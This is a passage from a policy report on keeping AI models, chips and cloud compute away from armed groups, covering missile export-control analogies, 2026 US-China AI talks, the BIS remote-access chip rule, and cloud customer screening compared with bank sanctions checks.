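Many of the missiles came from stocks that governments had already lost, which export rules could no longer control. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots*, looters emptied Iraq's depots in 2003 and thousands of missiles disappeared. A buyback seems to have recovered at least several hundred. Libya lost missiles in the same way after 2011. Even careful owners can have inaccurate counts. In one country, GAO found that American inspectors had counted about 30 percent more Stingers than the responsible US office had on record.

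Some groups got their missiles from states. In March 2007 a missile brought down a cargo plane over Mogadishu, and UN investigators reported that Russia had shipped the weapon to Eritrea in 1995. Eritrea denied supplying Somali fighters. The Wassenaar rules came too late to cover that sale, and Eritrea was not a member. Some Syrian rebels also obtained Chinese-made missiles despite the American refusal.

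American restraint in Syria is better evidence that supplier states changed their behaviour, though the United States might have held back even without an agreement, for fear of losing more Stingers. GAO found that none of the forums had a way to check whether members kept their promises. Destroying surplus missiles may have done more than the export rules. Code and Dagger, a security news site, reports that the United States says it has helped to destroy about 40,000, far more than the few thousand that were outside government control in 2004.

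### Would AI meet the same conditions?

States could agree to restrict shoulder-fired missiles partly because so few states made them. More than 600 million small arms were in circulation by 2006, roughly a thousand times the number of missiles. AI also has few original suppliers. Only a few companies design advanced chips, even fewer plants can make them, and few companies make the strongest closed models. But many firms rent out chips, and some resell access to other companies' models, so an armed group can seek access from more companies than the original suppliers.

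Published weights fail this condition almost completely because, although only a handful of developers may release the best open models, anyone who downloads one can pass on a perfect copy. A rebel who receives a missile can fire it or sell it, but he can't make more missiles from it. The Wassenaar states saw a similar danger in the technology for making missiles and promised "maximum restraint" in transferring it.

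One reason is that shoulder-fired missiles are distinct objects. Customs officers can learn to recognise them, and their owners can count them by serial number. The New York conference could not agree on a definition of small arms, and its final programme contains none. Chips are also easy to count in a warehouse, but a count would not reveal that an armed group was using them remotely in a foreign data centre.

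Weights are even harder to track. Someone can rename the file, compress it or retrain the model slightly until it no longer matches the original. A thief can also copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the monthly inventory used to find missing missiles would not detect the theft. API access involves no physical object, but providers can already cut users off. By contrast, the missile producers promised launch controls only for new designs and only when the technology was ready.

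Shoulder-fired missiles endangered the suppliers themselves. An armed group with one missile could attack an American, Russian or Chinese airliner at a foreign airport, so the suppliers had a reason to agree whatever they thought of any particular rebels. Most of what armed groups are known to do with AI, such as translating propaganda, gives distant suppliers much less reason to worry. Help with hacking or with a pathogen would worry them more, because the victims could be anywhere. Suppliers are therefore more likely to agree to deny armed groups the strongest models than to deny them AI in general.

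States may not need an attack to happen before they agree. The Wassenaar states adopted their first missile rules two years before the Mombasa attack, when all known attacks on airliners had taken place in conflict areas. But the wider pledges and stronger rules came after Mombasa, and no armed group has yet carried out a comparable AI attack that would prompt governments to act in the same way.

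**Shoulder-fired missiles have little civilian use.** Only armed forces need them, so exporters can refuse every buyer that is not a government without harming legitimate trade. Small arms have civilian buyers, and the United States argued in 2001, among other objections, that a governments-only rule would stop sales to hunters and collectors. AI differs most from missiles in this respect and is closer to small arms. A cloud company or chatbot provider that served only governments would lose nearly all its customers. It has to serve the public and pick out the few customers it must refuse, who have every reason to hide who they are.

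The weights of unreleased models are an exception. The public can use such a model through an API, so very few people or companies need a copy. A state could require permission for each transfer and set rules for storage, much as the missile rules do, without stopping ordinary customers from using the model. These rules would protect the weights only until someone stole or published them. Buying the weights back, as the CIA tried to do with its Stingers, would not solve the problem because the seller could keep a copy.

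## What have governments agreed so far about AI and non-state actors?

In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would work out how to keep the most powerful AI models away from non-state actors. By early December the two governments had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but their published passages on AI did not mention non-state actors. Larger groups of states have mentioned terrorists in several statements on AI, none legally binding.

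### Beijing, May

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the first day, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026).

Bessent was probably thinking of hackers more than insurgents. A month earlier, Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system, according to AsiaOne, and Bessent's department was helping the eleven largest American banks repair their software. He didn't say which kind of access he wanted to prevent. "Get a hold of" fits stealing a model's weights better than buying an account, and anyone could already buy an account with other leading models.

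China confirmed the talks but not their purpose. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. He spoke of AI serving human progress and the common well-being. AFP took the aim about non-state actors from Bessent's interview. A Chinese spokesman has little reason to repeat an American minister's phrase, so the omission is weak evidence that Beijing objected to the aim, but Bessent's interview alone doesn't show that Beijing had accepted it.

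The Americans and Chinese also gave different reasons for talking. Bessent said China was interested because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into the models and then take them to the world. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Beijing would find it awkward to sign a protocol that Washington presents as a set of American values, even if it agreed with all the terms.

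### Washington, September

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for the next summit (Qazinform, *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

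Lawder and Heavey (2026), in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, quote Bessent the next day as wanting to "start discussing protocols" so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers, among which he still named non-state actors. Qazinform adds that he meant the spread of cyber and biological weapons to them. In May he had promised a protocol to keep models out of the wrong hands. By September the two governments had not yet agreed on the dangers, with protocols to come later.

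Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for incidents. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry described both outcomes in nearly the same words but wrote "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The wording is so similar that officials had probably negotiated it. These are the firmest commitments on AI from the year's talks, and neither version mentions non-state actors.

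Talks between the United States and China commit the two governments to very little, since they can exchange views on a risk without doing anything about it. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their faith in AI as a way to compete makes it hard for them to act together.

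How useful the channel is depends on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text would cover a stolen model or an intrusion carried out with AI, and who would staff each end. If it covered stolen models, the United States could warn China that an armed group had a copy of an American model's weights, and China could tell its cloud companies to watch for it. If it covered only accidents and attacks that one country might blame on the other, it would leave out most of what armed groups do with AI.

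### Shenzhen, November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments next expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Testing could serve the aim he had set in May, since a developer can hold back a model if tests show it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that misuse was still on the agenda for other planned talks. The incident channel was not yet working, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

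Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control. The account does not connect AI with non-state actors, though it says Xi praised the two countries' joint work against drug trafficking and telecommunications fraud. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. According to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), a day later Washington had not published its own account and nobody had explained what the plan would contain.

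Bessent is also the source for the understanding on human control of military decisions. He told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement released after the talks contained this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. It concerns the two countries' own armed forces, so a state could keep a human in charge of all its own operations and still give a targeting model to rebels abroad.

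Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen too, and the three presidents issued a joint declaration. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war, but not AI. The presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi separately asked the three powers not to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, but he did not apply this to technology. All three countries hold vetoes in the Security Council, so a joint statement on AI and armed groups would have been unusually influential.

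After the trip, Trump said the United States and China could work together on AI safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The two presidents may soon have another chance to talk. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian news site aif.ru in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The G20 looks less promising for a wider agreement. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States had cut down the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

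### A pact without China

In November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and its partners Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the supply chains behind AI. According to VOA, the signers promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security.

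The declaration protects technologies whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give those actors a serious military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signers (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The weights of a leading American model could fit that description if an armed group stole them. A few processors rented to translate propaganda probably would not, because they would give the group no comparable advantage.

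The word "hostile" also leaves out the hardest cases, because a state does not regard the rebels it supports as hostile. The United Arab Emirates, for example, denies accusations that it arms the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army. A signer that did back such a group could give it an AI system and argue that no hostile actor had acquired anything. A promise aimed at armed groups would have to include the groups that signers support.

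For enforcement, the declaration relies mostly on each signer's existing rules, which the others promise to help enforce. This could still be useful, because the signers include important chip suppliers and data centre hosts. Tseng reports plans for five working groups. The one on AI security and resilience could take up armed groups' access to AI if its members wanted to.

The text does not mention China, but Beijing took it as directed at China. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to exclusive groupings. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Much the same checks would expose a front company in a foreign data centre whether it was Chinese or belonged to an armed group. China has good reason to want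 armed groups' front companies exposed but not Chinese ones, so it may refuse to help with checks it would otherwise support.

### What American and Chinese experts proposed

The Brookings essays are by four members of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The four had thought about this problem before the governments resumed their talks. They agree that the two countries should cooperate against the misuse of AI by non-state actors, but differ over how much such cooperation can achieve.

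Kyle Chan proposes three kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. Developers in both countries would follow common safety guidelines, so that if an American model refused to help a user with a pathogen, a Chinese model would refuse too. The two countries would tell each other about people who had tried to misuse their models, including what they asked for, how they behaved and who they might be. Officials would also have emergency channels for cases such as an attack that a group had disguised as coming from the other country.

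The governments have agreed on an emergency channel, and the planned exchange on testing is a small step towards common guidelines. They have not announced any arrangement for sharing information about users, although this would probably do the most to hinder armed groups. Anthropic found the cell in northern Yemen by examining its own customers, but a Chinese company looking at the same people's accounts would have had to discover the pattern itself.

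Sharing names would also be the hardest part to negotiate. A company that explains how it caught someone may reveal how others can avoid being caught. The two governments disagree about who is dangerous. China wants other states to act against ETIM, the Uighur militant group, but the United States took ETIM off one of its terrorist lists in 2020. American officials would suspect that some Chinese requests about "terrorists" concerned peaceful Uighur exiles. The countries might do better to start by sharing patterns of behaviour, such as a series of requests that together amount to designing a missile, without the users' identities. Chan notes that they have previously shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

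Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts they are enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear arms control easier, and states have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He sees more promise in screening the customers of companies that make DNA to order, and in having society at large monitor what leading scientists do. He argues that such measures will work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement.

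O'Hanlon's condition is probably too strict. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while they were arming opposite sides in Vietnam. They could agree despite their rivalry because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Zheng Lefeng similarly argues that the two rivals in AI can limit what third parties get without limiting their own development.

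Zheng nevertheless thinks that governments cannot simply apply the methods of nuclear control to AI. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists by guarding the materials, making each state police its own companies and citizens, and treating nuclear terrorism as universally unacceptable. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard. Zheng therefore advises governments to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and concentrate on preventing the most catastrophic uses.

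Zheng also wants to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities and the inputs behind them. That is compatible with this advice if states restrict a few functions, such as designing a pathogen, and leave ordinary uses open. A provider can do this with a model on its own servers, but hardly with chips it rents out. Broad limits on compute would therefore look to Zheng like the denial that the essay warns against, and probably to Beijing too, since China has already faced American chip controls.

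Qi Haotian similarly argues that cooperation should address specific dangers, proceed in small steps and leave room for economic development, especially in poorer countries. Both countries might start by adopting similar safeguards on how models answer chemical and biological questions, while their regulators and researchers hold technical exchanges and work through hypothetical crises together. The dialogue agreed in September roughly follows this approach. Its weakness is that it is slow, since the governments took six months to get from Bessent's protocol to an exchange on testing, and the models improved a great deal in that time.

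Qi does not think promises between governments are enough, and suggests a partial model in public health, where laboratories, companies and national authorities warn each other about outbreaks. American and Chinese AI companies could similarly warn each other about accounts they have banned. They might manage this sooner than their governments could, if export rules and competition law allowed it.

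All four writers treat non-state actors as a threat to both governments, which is truer of a group seeking a pathogen than of most insurgents. In November, Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Statements by larger groups of states

Governments have mentioned terrorists or non-state actors in at least four wider texts on AI and autonomous weapons:

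- **Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019.** The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, adopted eleven principles. One asks states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons to consider "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups".
- **China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023.** China called on countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups".
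- **Blueprint for Action, 2024.** At a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, about sixty states stressed the need to stop AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction "by state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". The United States endorsed the text and China did not.
- **General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024.** The Assembly expressed concern about the weapons' proliferation, "including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors".

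None of these creates a legal duty. The 2019 principles come from the parties to a binding treaty but are not part of it, and a state that considers the risk of terrorists acquiring a weapon can still build it. The General Assembly put its concern in the preamble, so it did not recommend any measure. A separate declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, covers how states use the technology in their own armed forces. The binding rules are still the older law against helping rebels and the Security Council's resolutions on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

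The texts also differ in scope. The 2019 principles and the General Assembly's resolution concern autonomous weapons, so they do not cover chatbot accounts or general-purpose models. The Seoul text is limited to weapons of mass destruction. China's initiative is the broadest, because it covers any misuse of AI, including propaganda and fraud. But it names terrorists, extremists and criminals, and a state that sponsors rebels would deny that they fall into any of these categories.

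China stated much the same aim almost three years before Bessent did. In the same initiative, it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and Mao Ning raised the same objection to the San Francisco Declaration. Washington and Beijing seem to agree more on who should be denied dangerous AI than on how to deny it to them.

They also disagree about where to negotiate. After the September summit, Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face on 23 September, but a binding decision there would need American consent. For now,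 the United States is more likely to act through its own export controls and agreements with countries that buy its chips.

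## Can states make cloud companies refuse computing power to armed groups?

Governments can forbid cloud companies to serve armed groups, and they mostly have done so for groups on sanctions lists. Getting a company to discover that an ordinary-looking customer works for such a group is much harder. In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule requiring data centres abroad to find out who is behind their customers. But the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, and it applies only to rentals of hundreds of chips.

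### How the American rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips. Many of them rented the chips instead. Companies in Southeast Asia could legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers, as the consultant Paul Triolo explains in Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. BIS issued a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

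Suppose a supplier wants to sell servers with advanced chips to a data centre in Norway. It has to find out whether the data centre rents to companies with headquarters in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. A German subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the supplier must also check for customers from unrestricted countries who train models for restricted companies or provide models to them.

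The supplier then has to work out how much computing power these customers get. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's power. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold, or 334 of the newer B200 (National Law Review, 2026). An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites, because BIS counts sites that work together as one. The length of the rental makes no difference, because TPP measures speed.

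Above the threshold, the supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of what the data centre is doing, which includes being aware that the activity is highly probable. BIS decides applications case by case. It expects the supplier to collect information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

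The Norwegian data centre also needs its own American licence if it takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after the servers arrive, even if it had no part in importing the hardware, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The supplier must warn the data centre of this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

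BIS also puts pressure on governments. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on the chips they can buy. BIS also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted.

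The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, which is a large gap. The chips in those data centres have never left the country, so nobody has exported them.

### What critics object to

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to do all of this. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS had for nearly twenty years not counted the sale of cloud computing power as an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed that bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate has not. If the Senate doesn't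 pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The legal dispute over whether renting out servers counts as an export matters less for armed groups than for Chinese companies. American sanctions law already covers services, so the Treasury can forbid a company from renting servers to a designated terrorist group even if the rental isn't an export.

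Companies also complain that BIS is applying a new interpretation of its rules retroactively. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a restricted company would use more than half of the centre's computing power, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review notes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims "contestable". Data centres that relied on the earlier advice now have a reason to say as little as possible about their old customers, which is a problem for a system that depends on such disclosure.

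WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have allowed each customer more than twice as much computing power without a licence. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters, data centres and cloud companies. BIS did not define how much computing power is "significant" enough for an existing data centre to need a licence, although it seems to mean the same 12 million.

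Analysts disagree more about the rule's effect than its purpose. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. It adds that the rule's impact will depend on how thoroughly the United States enforces it. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told NPR that American controls slow Chinese AI companies but leave the whole Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. If those chipmakers begin to export in large quantities, data centres could fill up with hardware that BIS does not control, and any checks attached to American chips would cover a smaller share of the compute for rent.

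China's foreign ministry has objected to the rule itself, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

### How much compute would an armed group rent?

An armed group could do a great deal without coming near the BIS threshold. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. In practice customers get perhaps 40 percent of that, so 758 of the chips running for thirty days would perform:

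758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

A customer at the BIS threshold would need almost thirteen months to reach the EU's systemic-risk level of 10²⁵ operations. A project of that size is plausible for a Chinese AI company, and BIS set the threshold with such companies in mind.

An armed group would be more likely to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing one a little further on new material. It might take an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and train it on 10 million tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly the length of a hundred books. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token:

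6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

One H100 would do that much arithmetic in about three hours. But a model of this size takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and an H100 holds 80, so the group would have to spread the model over several chips for a shorter time, or compress it and train only a small added part. Either way, the job would take a few chip-hours and cost about ten dollars, at the few dollars an hour that cloud companies typically charged for an H100 in 2025. A customer renting at the threshold could do the same job more than 180,000 times in a month.

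Running a model for many users takes more hardware than fine-tuning it, but still too little to reach the rule's threshold. A standard server with eight H100s has about 1 percent of the threshold TPP and enough memory to run open-weight models several times larger than the one in the example.

BIS could lower the threshold, but no number would separate armed groups from other customers. A threshold of one chip would cover the fine-tuning job, but also the work of every student and small company that rents a processor for an afternoon. The Institute for Law & AI's essay on misspecified rules describes how lawmakers rely on easily measured stand-ins for what they care about, and how people can exploit the gaps that a poor stand-in leaves. Compute is a reasonable stand-in for the ability to train a leading model, but it indicates almost nothing about whether the customer is an insurgent.

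The headquarters test is no better at identifying armed groups. The restricted countries include several with active armed groups, such as Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lebanon and Libya, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company headquartered in Libya therefore counts as restricted whether or not a militia owns it. Kenya is not on the list, so a Kenyan company owned by a local supporter of Al-Shabaab would not count, however much computing power it rented.

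The press release from BIS (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It doesn't mention terrorists or other non-state actors, despite Bessent's promise in May.

### What would a rule about armed groups need?

A rule aimed at armed groups would have to depend on who the customer is, apply to small rentals, and cover data centres at home as well as abroad. Much of the necessary law already exists. American sanctions forbid companies to serve designated terrorist groups, and the Treasury can fine a company that does so unknowingly. The Security Council's asset freeze also covers resources used for internet hosting, though lawyers could dispute whether that includes rented processors. But these laws do not specify how a cloud company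 should identify its customers.

The United States came close to requiring cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers. Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write the rules in January 2021, because hackers had been renting American servers for short attacks and leaving before investigators could trace them. The department published a proposal three years later, under Joe Biden. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to record and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email, telephone number and internet addresses, whatever the size of the rental. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help hackers.

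The 2024 proposal was much better suited to keeping computing power from armed groups than the 2026 rule is, because it covered even customers with one server. Cloud companies objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to competitors abroad. The department had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's order on AI, which was the basis for the proposal's section on large models.

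EU sanctions regulations leave each company to decide how it identifies its customers. In October 2025, the EU went further against Russia, banning the sale of high-performance computing and AI services to its government and to companies established there. Lawmakers can evidently ban computing services explicitly, but this ban, like the American rule, defines the forbidden customers by country.

China's Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since 2016, requires internet companies, banks and hotels to check customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who will not cooperate. Chinese cloud companies therefore ask for an identity document or a business licence. It is less clear how strictly they check foreigners who rent servers in their data centres abroad, the customers who matter most to other governments. The law also shows why some people fear such checks, since the Chinese authorities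 define terrorism broadly and can find out who rented any server.

An agreement between states would help because customers refused in one country can move to a provider in another. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compared nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international rules on overseeing compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits from international rules on distributing chips.

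Parts of the BIS rule would be worth copying. A chip supplier could demand proof that a data centre screens its customers against sanctions lists, and treat a failure to reply as a warning sign. This might not require a law. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in early November that at least 51 percent of their business must come from outside China. Few data centres can do without Nvidia's chips, so it could also require them to run basic identity checks on customers.

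### Resellers and front companies

A cloud company often doesn't deal directly with the person who uses its machines. It may sell in bulk to a reseller, which rents to smaller companies, which rent to the public. Each company in the chain may know only its own customers. Some websites also let private owners rent out spare processors to strangers.

Chinese companies have used these arrangements for years. iFlyTek, an AI company under American export restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The American authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast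 Asia. Governments found even these large customers hard to track, and an armed group would rent thousands of times less computing power.

Microsoft's experience shows how resellers weaken sanctions checks. In 2023 it agreed to pay the US government about $3.3 million over sales to people and companies under sanctions, mostly in Russia. It had sold software and services through distributors and resellers, and often lacked complete or accurate information about the final customers. Its screening also missed names written in Cyrillic, and companies that were not on a sanctions list but were owned by someone who was.

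The front company is the harder case because its papers may be genuine. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy it is to get one. They posed as would-be clients, some with profiles that suggested terrorist financing, and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in over 180 countries that set up companies for a fee. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for none. A cloud company that checked a customer set up this way would find a properly registered business with an address and a director.

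Cloud companies can't easily look up the real owner, either. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access to registers of company owners because it interfered too much with privacy. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to the government. Export controls have a similar gap. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to extend its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed entities, but suspended it that November. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

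### How well does screening work for banks?

Banks have screened customers against sanctions lists for decades, with far more staff and under far more legal pressure than cloud companies. Software compares each customer's name with the lists, and employees review possible matches. For larger or riskier customers, banks also ask who owns the business and where its money comes from. They then monitor the accounts and report suspicious payments to the authorities.

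The results of these checks are hard to measure, since nobody can count the payments that banks missed. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure covers all kinds of crime, and it leaves out any criminals whom the checks deterred from using banks. Armed groups' heavy use of cash couriers and informal money transfer suggests that they find banks risky. But they still move their money, and a group that could not rent servers might similarly buy a few gaming computers.

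Small differences in spelling can defeat name matching. In 2020 Amazon settled with the US Treasury over sanctions violations that included an order to an address in "Krimea", which its software did not recognise as Crimea. Arabic and Somali names can be spelled in many more ways. If a company loosens the match to catch them all, it gets false alarms. Banks commonly report that more than nine in ten of their alerts concern innocent people.

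Checking customers against a list also fails when the customer isn't on it. Most of the 11 September 2001 hijackers used their own passports to open American bank accounts in their own names. The commission that investigated the attacks found nothing in their transactions that should have alerted the banks. Anthropic could catch the Yemen cell because it saw what its users were doing, but a company that only rents out chips usually can't see what its customers do with them.

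Some companies make little effort to check their customers. In 2023 Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to pay the US government more than $4 billion in penalties. The Treasury found that it had failed to report over 100,000 suspicious transactions, some involving Hamas, Al-Qaida and ISIL. Binance had grown quickly by letting people open accounts with little more than an email address, much as smaller cloud companies do. The size of the penalty probably did more than the original rules to make other exchanges check their customers, so a duty on cloud companies to check theirs would need a regulator willing to impose similar penalties.

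Banks can also freeze money that is still in an account and sometimes recover a payment, whereas a cloud company cannot take back computing that a customer has already used. If its staff review a suspicious match the next morning, the customer will already have finished a three-hour fine-tuning job and downloaded the result.

### Who would pay for checking small customers?

Investigating a small company's owners would cost a cloud company far more than it earns from a ten-dollar rental. Large providers could spread the expense over millions of customers and automate most of the work. A small provider might stop serving individuals, or skip the checks and risk being caught. Strict rules could therefore push business towards the largest companies, which have the most to lose from a fine, and towards countries with no rules.

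In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of money-transfer companies that served Somalia, because the risk of a penalty outweighed the small profit. Somali families depended on those companies for money from relatives abroad. A cloud company under the same pressure might refuse every customer from Somalia or Yemen, including universities and hospitals. This would be legal, but it would do little to stop armed groups that could get access through a contact in Nairobi or Dubai.

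One privacy objection is that identity checks would leave copies of passports with hundreds of cloud companies, and thieves would try to steal them. Another is that some journalists and exiled dissidents who rent servers would be in danger if their own government could ask a provider for their names. An agreement that made states exchange customer records would increase that danger.

Governments could make customer checks cheaper and less intrusive by having cloud providers do them in stages. A provider would automatically screen the name of every paying customer, at little cost, and could rely partly on checks the customer's bank had already made. It would ask for proof of ownership only when a customer looked suspicious, such as a new company that paid in cryptocurrency and connected through servers that hid its location, or when a government sent a warning. The provider would also need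 the power to suspend an account at once and examine it afterwards, and innocent customers would need a quick way to appeal.

Such a system would catch careless groups and any front organizations that a government had already identified, but it would probably miss a supporter with a clean record who used a bank card to rent one server for an afternoon.

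## Can companies refuse API access to armed groups?

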